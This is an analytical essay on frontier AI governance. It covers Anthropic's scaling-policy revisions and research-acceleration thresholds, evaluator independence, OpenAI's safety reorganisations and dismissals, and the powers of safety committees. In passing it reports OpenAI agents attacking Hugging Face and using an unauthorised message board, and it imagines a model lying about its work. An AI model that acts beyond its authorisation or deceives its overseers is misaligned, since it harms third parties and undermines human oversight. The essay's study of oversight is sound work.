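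Anthropic argued in the new text that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes the company's complaint that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that government action on AI safety had been slow. Anthropic replaced the old promise with public goals for itself, a commitment to publish regular risk reports, and recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

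Mowshowitz made the critics' case at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on and had made future trust harder to build, both among developers and between developers and governments. He credited the company with admitting the change openly and in advance. In a second post he called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, so readers have to trust the company. He also cited Peter Wildeford, another commentator, who thinks voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic does not follow its own industry-wide recommendations while it is in the lead.

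Anthropic did retain some conditional promises to delay development. It will delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety measures, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained catastrophic risk. These promises do not apply when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell. Under OpenAI's competitor clause, by contrast, the stricter requirement stays in force when OpenAI is unsure what its rivals are doing.

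Anthropic's collective-action argument has merit, since a pause that merely hands the lead to a careless rival could make everyone less safe. But a promise to pause matters only when the developer has a reason not to pause. Competition is the most predictable such reason, and any developer could make the same argument at any time.

The answers to the four questions are mixed. Anthropic announced the change prominently and explained it. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, was not there when Anthropic made the original promises, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's log has redlines for version 2.2 and for the first three revisions after 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would be hard to read, but a list of the dropped commitments would have served the same purpose.

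It is harder to tell whether a model would have failed the old criteria. Under the lower of version 2.2's two thresholds for AI research, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a full argument that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its newest model, Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic kept much of the substance of the requirement, because it now writes about misalignment in its regular risk reports.

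Anthropic gave up more at the higher threshold, a model's ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Version 2.2 required such a model to have at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing it. Version 3.0 instead recommended security of roughly that strength to the industry. It also recommended protection against malicious employees, including the kinds of insider that version 2.2 had excluded from ASL-3. Less than nine months after this change, Anthropic declared that it had met a similar threshold, so the old promise may have been about to take effect when Anthropic withdrew it.

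Anthropic's later conduct is some evidence in its favour. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mowshowitz had reported in the spring that many people no longer expected the company to do anything that would much interfere with its business plans. The pause shows that Anthropic can still pause without a rule that compels it to, but it also means that Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends.

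### From the text to the finding

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November. Some of the changes tightened it. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve outside reviewers. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also rewrote the threshold for AI research:

| Version | Date | What crosses the threshold |
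|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Higher level: a model can dramatically accelerate progress |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | As in 3.0, but Anthropic makes clear that it means twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers |
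| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to accelerate further |

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' gains, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

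Version 3.4 also clarified that AI does not meet the threshold by offsetting a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI restored it, AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but this does not count because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace may continue without leading to it. The correction is reasonable but was poorly timed, because the new definition took effect on 8 July and the August risk report applied it to the models Anthropic had on 15 July.

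A company can also avoid the consequences of a vague or difficult threshold without changing the text, by finding that it has not reached the threshold yet. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. In the August report, Anthropic again found the threshold unmet. But it was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models, according to a news item on Webull, a trading platform.

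In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

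METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Still, most of the relevant researchers at METR, like those at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

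On the same day, METR published its own estimate, based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz quotes METR as estimating that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reading that interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she did not present this as METR's finding.

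With evidence like this, the finding depends largely on how the policy treats doubt. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic placed Opus 4 under ASL-3 under this rule because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. Under version 3.4, the AI-research threshold counts as met only "if we determine" that it is. An estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error would hardly have satisfied the old rule, but Anthropic could answer "not yet" under the new one.

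Three months later, Anthropic gave a different answer. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through successive versions of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. In the 2 November version, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In the 10 November version of the filing, it declared the threshold met, based "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on its observations of current models.

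The two November statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's direction. Relying on expectations is sensible, because benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is done. But expectations are harder to check than scores. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it had METR remove the relevant forecasts from the public assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were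 commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

The published measurements do not explain why the finding changed. METR's 1.97 for the August report and its 1.9 for October measure different things, but both are just under two. Anthropic may have had better evidence that it withheld. The discretion favoured caution this time, though a company about to sell shares might prefer the opposite. The law may have helped, since investors can sue if a filing omits a material risk.

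It is also unclear what the declaration requires Anthropic to do. At a minimum, Anthropic requires outside review of risk reports that are significantly redacted and deal with "highly capable" models, meaning models that it concludes have crossed this threshold. Its conditional promises to delay use the same definition. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but no existing model has, a strict reader could argue that neither commitment applies yet. Anthropic's broader plans for this stage do include outside review, and it has said it is still evaluating the implications.

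### An amendment procedure

Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It records every difference in a changelog, which is good practice, but outsiders have no time to object before a change applies. A stronger procedure would have six parts:

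1. The proposer signs a written request that sets the old and new texts side by side and gives the reason for the change. For every model in testing, it also states the result under each text.
2. Someone outside the evaluation and product teams classifies the change. It counts as a loosening if any result that fails the old text could pass the new one, or if any model that would trigger extra safeguards under the old text might escape them under the new one. Doubtful cases count as loosenings.
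3. The company publishes a loosening at least 30 days before it takes effect. Anthropic already gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report, so the period is practical. A tightening can take effect at once.
4. An independent body with no stake in the launch must approve a loosening. At Anthropic this could be the trust, if it had the power to refuse and not just a right to be consulted.
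5. No loosening applies to a model already under test. Testing begins when evaluators first run the assessment on any snapshot of that model, and later snapshots count as the same model.
6. The company keeps every old version public. Anthropic already does this for the safety goals in its roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of a goal that the company completed in October.

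Thirty days' notice would have changed two of the cases above. The footnote of 14 May 2025 could not have taken effect before 13 June, so Anthropic would have had to judge Opus 4 by the old text. The AI-research definition of 8 July 2026 could not have taken effect until 7 August, too late to apply to the models of 15 July.

The same discipline should apply to findings, because a company that cannot easily change a threshold will be tempted to reinterpret it. Evaluators should record their central estimate and its margin of error before anyone decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the company should publish both. If it is unclear whether the model has crossed the threshold, the company should assume it has, as OpenAI has done with its capability thresholds.

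Large developers nearly always have some model under test, so a looser criterion would often have to wait for the next one. That delay is a problem when the existing criterion is wrong. If a bug in the test fails every model, nobody should have to wait a month to release a good one. In that case, a named executive can override the failed criterion in writing. The old text and the failure both stay on the record, so others can judge later whether the test was broken.

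## Where evaluators report and who controls their pay and jobs

Dated criteria and a strict amendment procedure achieve little if the evaluator is afraid to report a failure. Her fear depends partly on her reporting line, the chain of managers who set her budget and computing power and decide whether to promote or dismiss her. A good reporting line mainly protects against suppression of findings, but it also reduces motivated reasoning a little, because people tend to adopt the outlook of the team whose success they share.

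### Four placements

A developer can put its evaluators inside a product team, under the head of research, under a separate safety executive, or on a direct line to the board. Companies vary, but the powers usually fall like this:

| Placement | Who sets budget and computing power | Who decides promotion and dismissal | What the evaluator hears early | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | The head of product | The manager responsible for the launch | Launch plans, users' complaints | Problems during training |
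| Head of research | The research chief, who also supplies the training runs | Research managers | Training data, early snapshots, odd behaviour as it appears | How customers will use the model |
| Safety executive | The safety executive, within a total that the chief executive approves | The safety executive | Incidents and results across all models | Informal news from the training team |
| Board | A board committee | The same committee, usually on an executive's advice | What executives tell directors | Daily contact with engineers, who may be guarded with her |

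An evaluator inside a product team has the least protection from commercial pressure, because the manager who promised the launch date also funds the tests that could delay it.

When evaluators report to the head of research, the conflict of interest is easier to overlook. The head of research may care little about revenue, but usually has to divide limited computing power between testing the current model and training the next one. Evaluators also benefit a lot from this arrangement, because they can spot a problem during training, weeks before colleagues who wait for the final snapshot of the model.

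A separate safety executive can defend evaluators against both the research and product departments. But if the safety executive and the head of product both report to the CEO, the CEO settles their disputes and usually wants to launch. The dispute at least reaches the CEO openly, whereas if evaluators report to the head of research, the same disagreement can end in a private conversation between a manager and a subordinate.

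Reporting to the board protects evaluators only as far as the board's own position is secure. OpenAI's directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman returned within days, and three directors who had focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats. Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that the later inquiry gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew.

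Access to senior executives is not enough if those executives also set the release schedule. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes two employees who emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say that no extra precautions followed.

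An evaluator can sit with the training team, attend its meetings and read its logs while someone outside the team sets her pay and decides whether she keeps her job. This avoids much of the trade-off between information and independence that people often see in deciding where to place evaluators.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk with a scheme called the three lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, works out how an AI company could use it:

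- The first line consists of the people who build and sell the product. They also manage its risks from day to day.
- The second line advises them, monitors them and challenges them. It usually includes the risk, legal and compliance teams.
- The third line is internal audit, a department that checks the work of everyone else and reports to the board. Unlike the other two, it does not belong to management.

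Alignment evaluators don't belong to just one of these lines. They do first-line work when they test a snapshot so that engineers can fix it, and second-line work when they dispute a claim that the model is ready. Many probably do both in the same week. Schuett is wary of giving second-line duties to existing safety teams because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A developer could separate the two roles by naming, for each model, which evaluators help with training and which judge whether the model is ready.

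The model has well-known weaknesses. Schuett cites critics who found that second-line staff in finance were often too close to the profit-seeking staff, lacked the expertise to challenge them, and did not always realise that they saw only what the first line chose to show them. Several layers of checking can also lead everyone to assume that someone else has caught a problem.

Even so, in a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit alone does. In one survey, 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same company, and managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceived rather than actual risk.

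Schuett (2023) developed the third line into a full proposal a year later in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. In most companies, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are. Schuett wants a chief audit executive to tell the board how far it can trust that report. Auditors would sit in on discussions of test results and challenge convenient interpretations. They would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework. An engineer who feared retaliation could take a concern to them without sending secrets outside the company.

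Internal audit suits alignment assessments because they depend so much on interpretation. Schuett concedes that an audit could have delayed a release such as GPT-4 by weeks or months, that few people know both AI and auditing, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Internal audit also can't replace evaluators, because auditors must stay out of the work they check.

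In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can override them and how warnings are passed on. Model audits need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly, while governance audits are cheaper, stay valid longer and delay releases less. Evaluators' pay and job security belong in the governance audit, so a developer could start examining them before the science of testing models matures.

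Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, so there would be roughly three releases between yearly audits. A short check before each major launch, in addition to the yearly audit, would catch a reorganisation that happened between audits.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has often moved its safety teams. These teams had different jobs, and only some of them assessed models, but critics tend to describe the moves as a single decline.

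OpenAI formed its Superalignment research team in 2023 and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. When co-leader Jan Leike left in May 2024, he complained that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team, describing this as integrating the group more deeply into its research. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, counted about 30 people working on the safety of advanced AI at the company before that year's departures and about 16 after them. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safe systems. The computing promise is the more useful part of the story for anyone setting up an evaluation team, because OpenAI named a share but announced no way for anyone outside management to enforce it.

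The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people. OpenAI broke up the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish, but he also told colleagues in his farewell message, reproduced by Obsolete, that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. He had raised concerns at OpenAI for six years, but as a senior adviser he probably ran less risk than a junior evaluator would.

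Mission Alignment had less to do with testing. OpenAI created the team to promote the company's mission, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls it the successor to Superalignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the team had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it.

The next changes matter more because they altered who controls the people who assess models. In March 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety. In July Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety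 systems since 2024, left the company. His interim successor, Saachi Jain, reported to Glaese, so a safety finding now had to pass through two research executives to reach the chief executive.

Chen explained this in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them in shorter cycles, which made safety harder to coordinate than ever. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics answered that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product.

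Within weeks, a dispute followed over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had catastrophic capabilities, in biology or hacking for example, and designed safeguards. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

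Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate areas, so they disagree partly over the word "disbanded". In practice, it matters whether anyone below Jain still looks across all the risks of one model. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. He was the third head to leave that post in about two years, after Aleksander Madry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. Such turnover weakens a team wherever it reports, because a new head needs time to learn when to object.

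CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the change. He said that the company's technological advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The argument for integration is reasonable, because a central team's warnings can be recorded without being acted on, while specialists who sit next to the engineers can get a problem fixed the same day.

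Later events give the argument some support. OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the reorganisation, so safety findings could evidently still delay or stop a model. But these decisions came in the months after the Hugging Face attack, when regulators and journalists were watching closely, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen when they were paying less attention.

Giving evaluators early access to training and a voice in decisions would serve the purposes Chen and Brockman describe, even if someone other than research managers set evaluators' pay and controlled their careers. Brockman's own position shows why this separation matters. He took over the ChatGPT product business in July, and employees told Frenkel and colleagues that he and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. An employee who wanted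 to slow a launch for security reasons might have had to persuade the executive responsible for the product.

### What is public about Anthropic

Anthropic has published rules about its safety policy but very little about its staff. A Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to this post, so there too a research leader held the main responsibility for safety judgments. Under version 2.2 of the policy, employees could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously, and the company promised a route to the board for complaints about the officer's own conduct. Anthropic also has a team that tries to find flaws in its alignment work.

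Anthropic has not made public who sets an evaluator's pay or who can dismiss her. OpenAI's reporting lines are better known largely because reporters obtained its memos, so ranking the two companies by their organisation charts would mostly measure press coverage. An assessor should ask both companies who signed each lead evaluator's last pay review.

### Shares and exit terms

Staff at both companies have unusually large sums at stake, because both have been preparing to sell shares to the public. CTech puts OpenAI's possible value at around $1 trillion. Suppose an evaluator's shares would be worth $1 million at that valuation, and that investors would value the company 5% lower if its next model slipped by three months. A negative finding that caused this delay would cost her $50,000 on paper. It might also prevent an accident that would cost her much more, but that loss is uncertain and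 may be years away.

An evaluator who is dismissed can lose far more than her salary, because employees who leave normally forfeit any shares that have not vested, meaning shares they do not yet fully own. If the manager in charge of the launch can dismiss her, he has influence over those shares as well as her salary.

Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity, often most of what they had earned, unless they signed a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Obsolete dates the practice to 2019 or earlier. It became public in May 2024 because Kokotajlo refused to sign and told a journalist. Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. It also released most former employees from the terms. Still, evaluators who worked there before then had good reason to think that speaking candidly after leaving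 could cost them their equity.

Anthropic had promised by version 2.2 of its policy that non-disparagement clauses would not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. This safeguard is easy to adopt, and an assessor can check it by reading the standard exit agreement.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had worked on alignment evaluations, Wang had co-led the writing of safety arguments for models, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it dismissed them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The company did not publicly identify the information or the outside organisation that had allegedly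 received it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and say they stayed within their job mandates. By their account, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it, and Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They say Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

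Korbak said on X that OpenAI told him only orally why it fired him. The company cited how he communicated with METR but gave no details of what he had said or when. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI rejected this the next day. Its research leaders wrote in a note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for doing so.

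The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation, possibly for good reasons such as the researchers' privacy. Any company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, whatever they work on. In April 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers, one of them from Superalignment, for alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

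Remaining evaluators who can't tell which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal will reasonably avoid more conversations than the rules require, whether or not the dismissal was justified. Korbak and colleagues write that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, though this is an impression and not a measurement. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. This request makes sense in either case, and it is more urgent because whistleblower law may not cover disclosures to private organisations.

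The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with METR. So far the company has not done so, and in November it announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned after the dismissals and explained why in The Atlantic. Mint quotes him as writing that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it does not take enough care, and that its approach to safety starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

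Robinson's essay is one account, by someone who chose to leave, but he was unusually well placed to judge because his team turned test results into published claims. He described the problem as cultural, which is different from alleging that results were tampered with. A better reporting line would only partly address a cultural problem.

### Evidence from banks and Boeing

Nobody has compared AI developers with different reporting lines, so the best evidence comes from older industries. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored the strength and independence of risk management at more than 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. The score reflected, among other things, whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced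 the board's risk committee was.

Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year also went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. But cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers in the first place. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the officers' effect from this one statistically, but no such method can fully rule out a bank's culture as the cause. The study still suggests that seniority and pay are worth checking. Whatever her title, a head of evaluation who earns a fraction of what the head of product earns will probably have less influence.

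Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid looked more directly at reporting lines in a 2012 study of US banks. Shares did less badly in the financial crisis at banks where the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. But shareholder returns are a poor measure of public safety, and here too the reporting line may not have caused the difference.

Boeing's system for approving aircraft designs is a closer parallel to alignment assessments. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf, although Boeing still pays them. Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, while it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX. According to a US House committee's final report in 2020, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey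 does not show that pressure changed any particular approval. But these employees had the backing of a federal regulator, which most alignment evaluators lack.

After two MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing reorganised the unit to protect its members from interference. An expert panel convened by the regulator reviewed the new structure, drawing on more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. In February 2024 it reported that the structure was better but still allowed retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by appointing an independent head of safety while research or product managers still score the evaluators' performance.

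### Minimum terms for an evaluator's post

Small developers may be unable to afford a separate safety department or a full audit team. They can still put these terms in writing before an evaluator starts work:

1. **Manager.** The person who sets her pay and rates her work has no responsibility for the launch, the revenue or the training run of any model she assesses. Product and research managers may comment on the quality of her work, in writing, and she sees the comments.
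2. **Resources.** The company fixes staff, time and computing power for each assessment before testing starts, in hours and not as a vague share. A cut needs the approval of a board committee, and the final report states what the team actually received.
3. **Access.** She can see training data, early snapshots, monitoring logs and incident reports without asking the team under review for permission each time.
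4. **Shares.** No bonus or grant depends on a launch date or a favourable result. Exit terms never put vested shares at risk or restrict lawful statements about safety.
5. **Outside contacts.** A written rule lists which organisations she may talk to, what she may share and who can clear a doubtful case the same day. If the rules are still changing, as they reportedly were during the Hugging Face investigation, she follows the latest dated version and is safe if she does.
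6. **Dismissal.** She receives the reasons in writing, with enough detail to answer them, and an independent director reviews the case before it becomes final. The company may suspend her access at once if it suspects a leak, but it keeps paying her until the review ends. The same review covers demotions and layoffs.
7. **Board access.** She meets a board committee without executives present at least every quarter and before each major release. She can also reach one of its members confidentially at any time.
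8. **Reorganisation.** If the company moves or closes her team, it names the new owner of every duty on the same day and tells the board what has changed. No move takes effect in the middle of an assessment.

The dismissal term will meet the most resistance, because it slows a decision that executives normally make alone. But it also protects the company. If an independent director had reviewed the evidence and confirmed the grounds, OpenAI could have said so in October without publishing any secrets.

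## Safety advisory groups and the power to stop a release

An evaluator whose job is secure can report that a model has failed, but someone else decides whether to release it anyway. Developers have set up committees and named officers to take part in that decision. People often say that these bodies have a "veto", a word that covers four different powers:

| Power | If nobody acts | Who can undo a "no" | What undoing it costs |
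|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The launch goes ahead | The executive who received the advice | Nothing, since he need not even reply |
| Advice with a written override | The launch waits for a signature | The same executive | He puts his name to reasons that directors, courts or journalists may read later |
| Hold | The launch waits for a higher body | The board or one of its committees | He has to persuade people who do not report to him, and loses time while he tries |
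| Final no | The launch does not happen | Nobody, for that model as it stands | The company has to change the model, rewrite the rule or replace the people who hold the power |

The difference between advising on a release and being able to hold it is clearest when everyone is busy. Suppose a safety group objects on Thursday to a launch planned for Friday, and nobody answers in time. The model still goes out on Friday if the group can only advise, but the launch waits if the group can place a hold.

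An executive who ignores the group's advice can claim afterwards that it was unclear or never reached him. He can't claim this if he has signed a written override that begins "I have read the group's objection".

Even a final decision to block a release depends on the rules that give the group its authority. Whoever appoints the members can replace them, and whoever wrote the rules can usually rewrite them, so an assessor should find out how long each change would take. If a company could do both within a week, the group can in effect only delay a release.

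### OpenAI's two bodies

OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, to gather expertise from across the company for its leaders and directors. Under the framework's April 2025 version, the group reviews the evidence on each covered model. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones.

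The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. Company leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster".

The group can therefore only advise, and its members have reasons to soften their advice. A member who objects to a launch may need the same leaders to reappoint her a few months later. OpenAI also expects the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is reasonable when a small fix is enough, but awkward for people who may have to recommend against a launch altogether.

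The written record is better than the group's formal power would suggest. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For models covered by its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what could foreseeably invalidate that justification. This comes close to a written override, but the group's recommendations only have to inform the justification, so an executive could satisfy the rule without mentioning that the group had objected.

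The group's remit is also narrower than its name suggests, covering dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The group has to judge safeguards against a misaligned model only once a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas. Under these rules, it would have no formal role in the release of a weaker model that lied about its work.

The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, has much more power. In September 2024, Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that OpenAI had given the committee the authority to delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, it has been a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring,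 the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms under which the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release. The terms also require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety.

The committee can at least put a release on hold. Its decision may also be final, since nothing in the published terms lets the chief executive reverse it, though the Foundation's board could presumably change the committee's membership. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines "safety and security" decisions, so outsiders do not know how far the committee's power extends.

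The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that it had also delayed releases many other times by asking for more information or data, and that it had met no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee's power exists in practice, although the public does not know which models were involved, how long the delays were or what the committee was worried about.

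The committee's independence is less certain. In 2024 its other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. According to Not For Private Gain, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and there was no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Part-time directors without staff must rely largely on what executives tell them. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, such as agents' use of an unauthorised message board.

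The situation has since improved because the committee gained a second member who is not also a director of the company it oversees. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join both its board and the committee, and he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government.

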